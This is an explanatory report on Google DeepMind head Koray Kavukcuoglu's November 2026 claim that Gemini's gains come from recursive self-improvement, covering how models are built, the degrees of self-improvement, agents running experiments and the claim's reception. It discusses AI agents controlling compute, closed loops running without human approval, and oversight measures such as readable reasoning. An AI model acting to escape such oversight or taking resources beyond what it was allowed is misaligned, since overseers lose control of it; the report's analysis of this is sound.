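# Koray Kavukcuoglu's claim that Gemini models are improving themselves (November 2026)

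## What does it mean for an AI model to improve itself?

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. The idea dates from the 1960s and remained theoretical for decades. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, credited self-improvement with the latest gains in Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, according to *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), the Arabic version of a Financial Times interview. The significance of that claim depends on how much of the work the AI systems do, since people use the same term for anything from a chatbot that corrects its own draft to a laboratory that could run without researchers.

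The word "self" causes some of the confusion, because a model usually helps to make a successor rather than rewriting itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore treats the "self" as purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whether or not any single program does.

### How Google builds a Gemini model

A model such as Gemini is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set up a training process to find these weights rather than choosing them by hand, and most of the skilled work goes into that process.

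The work starts with data. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google gathered web documents, code, images, audio and video for the model, along with licensed collections, data from users of its products and AI-generated synthetic data. It then removed duplicates and filtered out harmful or poor material. People choose the sources, write the filters and decide how much of each kind of data to use. An AI system could write the filtering code, grade documents for quality or produce examples where real ones are scarce.

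Pre-training comes next and is the largest stage. The network predicts each next piece of the data, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The result is a base model, from which developers can make several released versions. Pre-training can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which is why so much in AI depends on compute, the computing capacity needed to train, test and run models. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the company trained the model on groups of 8,960 chips spread over several data centres, and that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour.

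People design the network's structure, write and debug the training code, watch the run and choose its settings. One setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. In the simplest form of training, each step replaces a weight *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is the learning rate and *g* measures how steeply the error rises as that weight grows. Training becomes unstable if *η* is too large and wastes compute if it is too small, so engineers vary it on a schedule, commonly raising it briefly and then lowering it. No formula gives the best schedule for a new model, so they try candidates on small networks and compare the errors. An AI system could do nearly all of this work, including suggesting a schedule, writing the code, running the trials and reading the curves.

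Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to favour the attempts that score higher. The scores may be based on people's preferences, an automatic check (such as whether a program passes its tests) or another model's judgement. Writing examples and ranking answers takes a lot of human labour, much of which AI systems can take over. Google described "leveraging the model itself to assist in these processes" as a key focus for Gemini 2.5.

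Google makes its smaller Gemini models partly by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the predictions of a large one. This also uses one AI model to help make another, but the small model learns what the large one can already do. Distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to use without directly improving the best model.

Evaluation runs alongside training and continues after it. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with automated and human evaluations. Specialist teams from outside the development group, supplemented by automated attacks, tried to make the model break its rules, and people reviewed the results that automated safety tests had flagged. AI systems can write test questions, grade answers and search for weaknesses. Deciding which tests matter and whether a good score reflects a real ability is harder to delegate to them.

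The last stage is release, when Google reviews a model's ethics and safety, then puts it into the Gemini app, its search engine and the interfaces that other companies' software uses. An AI system could prepare the documents and software for a launch. But deciding to launch requires authority as much as skill, and a company would have to choose to give an AI system that authority.

All these stages involve two kinds of work. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea). For example, implementing a new schedule is engineering, while suspecting that the schedule is limiting the model and deciding that this is worth testing on a thousand chips for a week are both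 research.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined such a machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

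Good also answered objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that this overlooked the intelligence explosion: if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. Another objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could instead gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

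Much of the argument's force comes from defining the machine as better than everyone at everything, which includes designing machines. The core argument gives no reason to think that each generation will improve on the last by as much as the one before did, or that the improvements will come quickly. It also starts with a machine that already surpasses people. Nobody needs to assume that about Gemini, because a model can be useful in a laboratory long before it surpasses the people who work there.

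Good expected that, until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship, which fits 2026 rather well. Good also guessed that the machine would be built around an artificial neural network, and that finding the right parameters for it would take successive approximation, by speculation, theory and experiment, which is how engineers still look for a learning-rate schedule.

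The distinction between designing a better machine and improving oneself has also survived, and current practice is mostly design. According to its model card, Gemini 3 Pro "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". When an existing model contributes to a new one, it does so from outside, through code, data and experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that improvement can run through a whole system of agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The exceptions include some research systems that adjust their own weights while in use and others that edit their harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions, tools and memory. Editing the harness is the closest current practice comes to an AI that rewrites itself, and it can leave the underlying model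 unchanged.

### Four degrees of self-improvement

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The software developer Simon Willison defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison, 2026), a standard that any laboratory with good coding assistants could meet. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that researchers use the same terms for fundamentally different ambitions. They sort the work by what the system improves and who checks the improvement.

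Suppose an engineer asks a model for a learning-rate schedule. The model drafts one, rereads it, notices that the rate stays high for too long and offers a second version. This improves the answer but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next engineer to ask starts from the same place. The same is true when a model such as Gemini "thinks" at length before answering. It uses more compute on the problem, but the skill it applies came from earlier training. Chen and colleagues review research that found that, without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. A model that has run no experiment has no error curve to check its schedule against, so its second version may only look more plausible than the first.

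The next degree is assistance. An engineer thinks of holding the learning rate steady for most of the run and then dropping it steeply. The model writes the code for a dozen variants, fixes a bug, plots the results and identifies two runs that failed for unrelated reasons. The engineer chose the question, judges the evidence and decides whether to use the new schedule in the next big training run. If the schedule is used and works, the model has contributed to its successor, but only through decisions a person made. Assistance can save a great deal of time, but it does not by itself establish a self-sustaining process, so a rising share of AI-written code is weak evidence for one.

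Agents reduce people's involvement further. An agent is a model that has a goal and tools and takes many steps on its own, such as writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again. Chen and colleagues call a model an agent only when it works in a loop like this, not when it is called once for a single answer. People can give agents a goal, a score and a compute budget, and let the agents choose the experiments.

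In 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy built autoresearch, a small and much-copied example. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes how an agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, and then checks how well the model predicts text held back from training. The measure is bits per byte, roughly the information the model still needs to identify each character, so lower is better. Because the time is fixed, a change can help only if the model gets through more text in five minutes or learns more from each piece. The agent may alter the learning-rate schedule, the network's layers and much else, according to the training company Data Science Dojo. People write the research agenda in a separate file, and the agent cannot change the scoring code.

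Karpathy left the agent running for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training, and that the same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. This transfer is the most interesting part of the result, because a schedule that suits a five-minute run could easily be wrong for a three-month run. But the larger model was still fairly small. Full-size training is too expensive for hundreds of attempts, and *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) notes that earlier methods for automating such choices all assumed cheap trial and error.

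Other experiments give agents more freedom. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), people set up the system once but chose none of the trials. One agent found a bottleneck in the training code, and later proposals used the time it had freed to train on more text, which raised the score. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) goes further, giving one general-purpose model every research role, from proposing ideas to keeping records, over hundreds of hours of chip time.

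This work is not recursive merely because an AI system does it. In Karpathy's experiment, the agent runs on a large commercial model, such as Claude, and tunes a small one that never replaces the agent's model, so finding a good schedule does not make the agent better at finding the next. Gemini's improvement would be recursive if Google used the discovery to train a new Gemini that then searched better than the old one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that makes the same distinction. "Weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while the "strong" kind improves the ability to improve.

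In a closed loop, AI systems produce successive generations of models without needing people for any step. Agents would decide for themselves that the schedule was worth studying, and would divide the compute between that question and many others. They would test the best candidate at larger and larger scales, train the next model with it, decide whether the result was good enough, and use the new model to develop its successor. Chen and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any system that generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review, and even by that standard they found few examples. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe systems in which an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the outcome. In 2026, Anthropic wrote of full recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet".

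A closed loop would still need chips, electricity and someone to pay for them, and people could still watch it, but the work would continue if they did nothing. If a new Gemini model cannot start training until a researcher approves the plan, the loop is open at that point, even if agents wrote all the code and chose every experiment behind the model.

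## What did Kavukcuoglu say in November 2026?

Kavukcuoglu spoke about self-improvement twice that month. On Google DeepMind's podcast, released on 19 November, he said that AI agents control part of the laboratory's compute and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini, but that full recursive self-improvement is still some way off. In a Financial Times interview ten days later, he attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases to recursive self-improvement. Both statements can be true only if the term meant something much weaker in the interview than the "full" kind he described on the podcast.

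The press reports mostly paraphrase him, sometimes working from another outlet's paraphrase, and they differ on how much of Gemini's progress he attributed to self-improvement.

### The podcast of 19 November

The episode, *Gemini and the path to AGI with Koray Kavukcuoglu*, runs for 47 minutes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions differ. According to Google DeepMind's description of the episode, reproduced by the podcast directory moon.fm (2026), the host is Professor Hannah Fry, who had last interviewed Kavukcuoglu seven years earlier. The description lists him as senior vice-president of Google DeepMind and chief AI architect at Google, and calls recursive self-improvement "the topic on everyone's mind".

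Schock (2026) gives a detailed but third-hand account in *Deepmind*, an article on a German smart-home site that uses AI tools for its research and writing. Schock worked from a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, did not check the recording, and warns that the wording is approximate. In this account, agents control part of Google DeepMind's compute and plan, run and evaluate some of the experiments for the next Gemini model themselves.

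Giving an agent control of compute is a bigger concession than it may sound, because a laboratory usually has more ideas than chips to test them on, and whoever allocates the chips decides which ideas get tested. An assistant working on the learning-rate schedule, for example, writes the code for a test that a researcher has ordered. An agent with its own chips could identify the schedule as a possible problem, start a hundred short runs, stop the ones that go badly and use the remaining compute on a different idea, all before a researcher looks at the results. If Kavukcuoglu described the arrangement accurately, some of the work on the next Gemini has gone beyond assisting researchers.

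How far beyond is less clear. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, writes that the agents choose the experiments, handle the budgets for them and do the work. Schock writes that they plan, run and evaluate experiments, but does not say who chooses the questions. An agent can plan an experiment in detail after a researcher has chosen the question, and laboratories have found choosing the question the hardest part of research to hand over. Neither writer quotes Kavukcuoglu on this. Faisal also gets Kavukcuoglu's title wrong, calling him a research vice-president. Schock's more modest version is safer to rely on, though it too may leave out something from the recording.

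Schock notes that The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that agents already handle parts of model training under human supervision. That suggests Kavukcuoglu was describing an existing practice rather than a plan, though it leaves open how much the agents decide for themselves.

In the body of the article, Schock reports Kavukcuoglu as saying that *full* recursive self-improvement has not yet been reached. In the summary at the top, which omits "full", the laboratory is still some distance from recursive self-improvement of any kind. Someone who read only that summary and then the Financial Times headline would conclude that he had reversed himself. Faisal keeps the word "full" but puts the goal further off, describing it as "still far away".

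Other remarks on the podcast suggest that people still do much of the work. Kavukcuoglu described each generation of Gemini as a hand-built, one-off piece rather than the output of a finished formula, and said that teams were already working on its successors in parallel. He also said that the laboratory had moved away from separate teams for projects such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and towards one general approach for both science and products. This may make self-improvement easier to pursue, since a better general model, unlike a better protein model, can help with work on the next one. But people chose to make this change, and they could have done so without any research agents.

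Kavukcuoglu argued that no test will ever show that AGI has arrived, because no benchmark captures the core of intelligence. This was an unusual view for the head of a laboratory that publishes benchmark scores with its models. In his view, AGI begins when people trust everyday products enough to leave decisions to them, much as they do with colleagues.

This standard has an obvious weakness, since people may trust an incapable system or refuse to trust a capable one. But it fits what he said about compute. Researchers who let agents decide how to use scarce chips are trusting them in the way he had in mind, if only with a limited budget and inside one company. He also acknowledged that current models can depict flowing water or a collision convincingly without understanding the physics exactly.

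On control, he said Google DeepMind deliberately does not reward the agents' visible reasoning in training, so that people can read what an agent intends before it acts.

### The Financial Times interview

The newspaper published the interview on Sunday 29 November. *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (Techkoll, 2026), a report on a Swedish AI news site, linked to it at 7:01 that morning (6:01 in London). *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from the same day, also gives the 29th. The competing date of 30 November appears to come from articles published a day later, such as *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026), which went online on the evening of the 30th.

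The headline was "Google DeepMind chief says recent leap in AI capabilities is from self-improvement". Read literally, it gives the leap a single cause. Newspapers shorten what people say to make headlines, so this one is not evidence of Kavukcuoglu's exact words, and it leaves out any other cause he may have acknowledged.

The paraphrases are more cautious, but they disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, says he described self-improvement as "a major factor" in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Faridi calls it "a significant factor" in Google DeepMind's improved standing among its competitors. 羅 writes only that the gains and the faster releases are related to progress in self-improvement. The strongest paraphrase is in another Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破*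 (2026), which says he attributed the faster pace mainly to self-improvement.

These differences change what the claim means. If self-improvement is a major factor, it could account for a quarter of the progress, with new data, more chips and better ideas from researchers supplying the rest, but the main factor has to contribute more than any other. A laboratory's standing depends partly on what its competitors do, so it can rise without any unusual gain in its own models. Techkoll, 羅, 商傳媒 and The News International all report the claim without quoting him directly. Their versions support the conclusion that he named self-improvement as an important cause of the recent progress, but not that he called it the only cause or the largest.

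It is also unclear what he meant by the term. 羅 explains it as AI taking part in model development, for instance by helping write code, design experiments or analyse test results, after which the improved model joins the next round. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, lists designing architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging. 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026), a Chinese business report, describes a technology that lets AI systems improve themselves. Some or all of this may be the reporters' own explanation rather than Kavukcuoglu's.

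The first two descriptions are more plausible than the third. Writing code, generating data and tuning settings are separate activities, and a laboratory can automate one while people still do the others. Calling them all a "technology" makes them sound like a single invention that Google switched on before the recent releases. The models' contribution more likely grew unevenly, which would make its effect on any one release hard to isolate.

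According to 羅, Kavukcuoglu also argued that Google stays competitive because it designs its own chips, builds its own data centres and puts its models into its own software. The News International reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. More compute can improve a model and shorten the wait for the next one even if AI systems contribute nothing to the research. The interview therefore included an alternative explanation for at least some of the progress, which the headline did not mention.

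Kavukcuoglu also said, according to Techkoll, that the success of the latest models had made the group a leader at the frontier of AI again. 羅 reports that he said Google's long-term goal was to be the first to reach AGI, and that he claimed record daily use for Gemini 4 Neon, the newest model, without saying how many people used it. He added that Google would not give up human oversight entirely.

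### Do the two interviews conflict?

The answer depends on which degree of self-improvement Kavukcuoglu meant each time: assistance, agents that run their own experiments, or the closed loop. A model that revises its own answer doesn't count here, because the revision contributes nothing to a successor model.

On the podcast, Kavukcuoglu said that agents run experiments but that the full version, which most naturally means the closed loop, does not yet exist. In the Financial Times, by most accounts, he credited Gemini's gains to AI systems that help people develop models, and perhaps to some work by agents. A laboratory can have a good deal of such help and agent work and still be far from a closed loop, so the interviews are compatible. They would contradict each other if he had used the term in the newspaper as strictly as Anthropic does, because he would then have credited Gemini's gains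 to something he had just said was still some way off. None of the explanations that accompanied the interview requires that reading, and Faisal writes that Kavukcuoglu "stopped short of claiming the loop runs on its own".

He may also have changed his mind between the two, though that is unlikely. They were published ten days apart, but he may have spoken on other dates.

The compatibility makes the newspaper claim less striking. Much of the interest in recursive self-improvement comes from the idea that each generation of models will build a better one with less and less human help. If Kavukcuoglu meant that models write code and help to analyse tests, he was describing something that many software companies do, even if Google does it at unusual scale and the software is another AI model.

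The faster releases are also easier to explain than the gains in ability. If models halved the time engineers spend writing and fixing code, Google could release new versions sooner without making them any better than the ones it would have released later. For self-improvement to explain a leap in ability, the AI systems must have found something that people would have missed, or saved people enough time to try more ideas. Kavukcuoglu may have meant either, but the reports give no example of a discovery by an AI system that went into a released Gemini.

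Kavukcuoglu was also discussing different models in the newspaper interview and on the podcast. In the interview he was explaining models that Google had already released, while on the podcast he was describing experiments for a model that did not yet exist. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), a technology site's report, treats the podcast as evidence for the interview in its opening lines. The headline attributes a Gemini breakthrough to recursive self-improvement, and the line beneath it adds that agents already control part of the compute for the next generations of Gemini. Readers will naturally take the second statement as the explanation of the first. Agents may well have run similar experiments for the released models, but Kavukcuoglu's statement about the next Gemini does not establish that.

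The word "recursive" also implies a loop in which each model helps build the next. Google made four releases in a few weeks, but neither 羅 nor The News International reports Kavukcuoglu as saying that each model contributed to the next. So the evidence so far is only of AI helping with AI research, which is necessary for recursive self-improvement but could also level off.

### What he did not disclose

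As Faisal notes, Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed what share of its compute the agents control or what kinds of experiment they run. Accounts of the podcast also don't make clear which steps need a person's approval. The claim that agents control part of the company's compute would be true if they had 1% of the chips and used them to tune settings on small networks, with researchers occasionally adopting a result. It would also be true if they had half the chips set aside for experiments and chose most of the ingredients of the next model.

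Even an outsider who knew the exact share could not tell how much the agents had achieved. Most of the experiments that Karpathy's agent ran led to no useful change, and a researcher might have found the best changes with fewer attempts. A large share could mean that the agents are productive, or that they are wasteful and Google has spare chips. To judge their contribution, an outsider would also need to know how many of their findings went into the finished model, how much each one improved it, and what people would have found with the same time and chips. Schock points out that the accounts contain no measurements for the agents' experiments.

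The Financial Times claim has the same weakness. Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement important but did not say how large its effect was in any of the reports. He has access to internal results that could support the claim, which is a reason to take it seriously. But he also runs the laboratory whose progress he was describing, and it wanted recognition at the time for having caught up. The News International supplements the interview with figures on AI-written code from a Google safety report. Those figures help show how engineers work, but a company can write most of its code with AI even if most of a model's improvement comes from something else.

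### How commentators received the claim

Faisal took the Financial Times interview as confirmation of "what many in the AI world have suspected for months", and had earlier called Google DeepMind one of the first leading laboratories to confirm publicly that it had let its own systems make decisions about resources. That article also predicts, without naming a source, that the agents' share of compute will grow. The prediction is plausible, since a laboratory that gets good results from agents will want to give them more chips, but nothing Kavukcuoglu reportedly said commits Google to it.

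Schock was less enthusiastic. He wrote that people who use Gemini will notice nothing directly for now, although new models could follow one another more quickly because agents can run trials around the clock. He thought users would ultimately care most about whether their assistants became more reliable. That is a sensible way to judge the product, but it would be weak evidence for Kavukcuoglu's claim, because Gemini could become more reliable for reasons unrelated to agents.

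The Taiwanese reports presented the interview as news about the AI industry. 羅 wrote that competition in AI had spread to the research process itself. 商傳媒 noted that OpenAI and Anthropic are also developing systems that improve themselves, and that Recursive, a start-up devoted to such systems, had recently raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Investors evidently find the prospect credible, but the sum reflects their hopes for such systems and is little evidence of what Gemini has already done. Both outlets, like Schock and The News International, reported the claim without quoting a researcher from outside Google on whether it was true.

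## How did Kavukcuoglu come to run Google DeepMind, and what had the lab said about self-improvement before?

Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, less than four months before he credited self-improvement with Gemini's gains. By then the lab had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of its best-known researchers had left or were about to leave. Its senior people had been talking about self-improvement since January, usually as something still to come.

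### The change of leadership

Demis Hassabis had led DeepMind since co-founding it in London in 2010. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis was handing over the lab's daily running. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and still headed Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the development of Gemini, the lab's long-term research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's developer tools.

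Google did not appoint a new chief executive of DeepMind. Google's *Featured authors* gives Kavukcuoglu's title as "SVP [senior vice-president], Google DeepMind and Chief AI Architect, Google". Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, calls him chief AI architect of Alphabet, and headlines that call him DeepMind's "chief" can give the impression that he inherited Hassabis's post. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), some DeepMind employees took the lesser title as a sign that their once-independent unit was losing influence within Google.

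On the same day, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving after 27 years to found a company called Discovery Loop. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all senior Google researchers or engineers, went with him. The company wants to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, and plans to apply its automated research system to its own AI designs first, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. This is a plan for recursive self-improvement, and Google is backing it as a founding investor and supplier of compute. Dean told the New York Times that the team might make decisions that were not in the company's purest financial interests. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* interpreted this as a reason for leaving a public company.

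### Thirteen years at DeepMind

Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for more than 13 years. In his message, Pichai credits him with starting its deep learning team and leading the work on DQN and WaveNet. DQN was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen images and the score. Its neural network estimated how many points each possible move would eventually bring, and improved those estimates by playing. WaveNet generated speech by predicting a sound wave one tiny sample at a time.

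He also knew the laboratory's software unusually well. In a May 2026 conversation, which The Transcript Desk edited and published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he recalled reviewing nearly all of DeepMind's code when it was a start-up of about 55 to 60 people. Dean flew to London while Google was considering buying the company. After a day of slide presentations, he asked to see the code, and Kavukcuoglu took him through it file by file.

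By 2025 Kavukcuoglu was DeepMind's chief technology officer. That June, Pichai gave him the new post of chief AI architect, with the rank of senior vice-president and the job of leading Google's AI-powered product development (Reuters, *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, 2025). He moved from London to California, and for the next 14 months he reported to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Hassabis as chief technology officer. He therefore already held the rank and the architect's title when he took over the laboratory in August 2026.

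He had also been managing much of Gemini's development before the change. Hassabis told staff that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while", and praised the progress of Gemini 4, which Google had not yet released. It is therefore hard to treat August as a fresh start. Kavukcuoglu shares responsibility for the summer's delays, and the models Google released that autumn grew out of work that began while Hassabis was still chief executive.

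### Why Google changed the leadership

Pichai said the change would free Hassabis to concentrate on shaping the future of AGI, a role the two men had long discussed. He added that Google had to "accelerate all this work", but did not mention any delayed model. A spokesperson told Axios that the moves of Hassabis and Dean were unrelated. On the choice of successor, a source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis and had handled Google's internal politics well.

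Reporters put more weight on the laboratory's troubles. At its developer conference in May, Google had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. Three engineers at the laboratory blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). One of them said the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

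In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. An engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter against a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news of the reshuffle.

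Nolan's account of the mood inside the lab relies on four current and former employees, most of them anonymous. Google disputed parts of it, including the claim that power was moving from London to the company's California headquarters, although the lab's new head works there and reports to Pichai. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve on coding.

That admission matters for the November claim because coding agents are the main way AI systems help to build models, so a laboratory whose models are weak at coding gets less help from them. If Google fixed the weakness during the autumn, Gemini would have become both a better product and more useful to the people building its successor. That could explain why Google suddenly began to mention self-improvement when describing its work. But one of the engineers also said that Google usually responds to failure with a huge reorganisation,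 moving compute and changing priorities. Such a reorganisation could have improved Gemini's coding on its own.

### From "remains to be seen" to a date

On 20 January 2026, Hassabis debated Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Amodei expected AI to match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027, because models that write code and do research would help to make better ones, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Hassabis was more cautious, giving human-level AI a 50% chance by the end of the decade. According to a transcript by Versolexis, he said it "remains to be seen" whether the self-improvement loop "that we're all working on" can close without a human in it.

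In the spring Mostafa Dehghani, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on Gemini, told the interviewer Matt Turck that each generation of models was already building heavily on the one before. According to a summary in Video Highlight's *AI is Already Building AI*, he thought the whole process could eventually run without people, at which point compute would become the main constraint. He considered evaluation a critical obstacle to full automation, because a loop can only improve what it can measure. Teams move fast once they have a concrete test, but nobody has a good one for much of what people want from a model, such as medical advice, which a program mostly can't check the way it can check a mathematical proof.

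Dehghani also wanted infrastructure in which models could safely do engineers' work, and a wider variety of environments for them to practise in. He warned of model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' output, without any signal from outside, become narrow and lose their general ability. And he worried about reliability on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and can't repair its mistakes, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. At 99.9%, it finishes about 61% of 500-step tasks.

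Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they show why a slight improvement in reliability may greatly increase the amount of work people can hand to agents. A laboratory could honestly regard long autonomous experiments as impractical in the spring and depend on them by the autumn. Better reliability doesn't help with Dehghani's problem of evaluation, though, because an agent that works for a week without error still needs a way to tell whether the model it produced is better.

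In May, around the time of Google's developer conference, Hassabis told Axios that the industry was seeing "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. This report earlier called that assistance. He expected the stronger kind of self-improvement to bring "clear gains in terms of speed of your research", along with risks. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) noted that systems were not yet getting better on their own.

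Kavukcuoglu was more specific that month. Just after the launch of the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, he, Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals discussed Gemini's past and future with Logan Kilpatrick, a colleague at Google DeepMind. He said he cared most about what he would be using the next day for his own engineering and research, and whether his colleagues would be happy with it or complain to him. Later the group discussed agents that improve Gemini and model components that models generate. Kavukcuoglu, Dean and Shazeer expected that within a year they could point to significant improvements that models had made.

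Google DeepMind staff began to give dates for the stronger version at the Agentic AI Summit in Berkeley on 1 and 2 August. On a panel, Vinyals, still a Google DeepMind vice-president, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that recursive self-improvement might arrive by 2027 or 2028. Vinyals also divided it into "Ideation, Implementation, Experimentation and Evaluation", according to the organisers' newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). The division is useful because a laboratory can automate the four at different speeds. Coding agents had made the most progress on implementation, while Dehghani worried most about evaluation.

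Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, gave a similar estimate at the same event, saying that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would probably arrive within a couple of years. Sekhon had joined in April from the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and had been a professor of statistics before that. He thought existing technology did not yet qualify, but he saw "precursors" in the way AI companies use models to help design parts of other models. He thought this "should not be shocking", since people had used steam engines to make the next steam engine. These details come from *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* (Efrati, 2026), an article in The Information.

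The steam-engine comparison makes self-improvement sound less dramatic than Sekhon may have intended. Steam engines helped to make better engines for more than a century, while people remained in charge of the designs. A technology can contribute to its own improvement for a very long time without the process getting out of control or becoming autonomous.

### Did the May forecast come true?

Kavukcuoglu credited Gemini's progress to self-improvement six months into the forecast's one-year window, so if he was right, the forecast came true early. Of the four people in the May conversation, only he was still in a position to make it happen at Google. Shazeer had gone to OpenAI within weeks, and Dean and Vinyals were leaving by early August.

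But the three had expected to be able to *point to* improvements, and the published accounts of the November interview contain no example. Google could give a simple, convincing one by describing a change that an agent proposed, naming the Gemini model that includes it, and comparing training runs with and without it. Karpathy's small experiment met most of these criteria.

Whether the forecast has come true also depends on what counts as an improvement made by a model. Google already had plenty of Hassabis's soft self-improvement in May, so if the three researchers had meant only that, their forecast would have been true the day they made it. They must have meant something more, most plausibly changes that a model found or designed. The agents that run experiments for the next Gemini are doing the right kind of work to produce such changes, and their results may well fulfil the forecast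 before it expires in May 2027. Kavukcuoglu had announced that it was already fulfilled, but the public evidence from November did not demonstrate this.

The wording had also changed. In May, Hassabis called AI help for engineers "soft self-improvement", and in August Sekhon saw only precursors of recursive self-improvement. By the end of November, Kavukcuoglu was, by most accounts, crediting recursive self-improvement without either qualification. The change surely reflects some progress, since agents had become more capable and had their own share of the compute, but it may also be partly a bolder name for the same kind of work.

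### What Google gains from the claim

The bolder name, recursive self-improvement, mattered financially. Sekhon called it a "key part of the investment thesis" for AI, meaning the argument that justifies spending so much on data centres. He said in the same talk that revenues from AI "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far". He warned of an "air pocket", in which companies spend the money and the revenues fail to appear.

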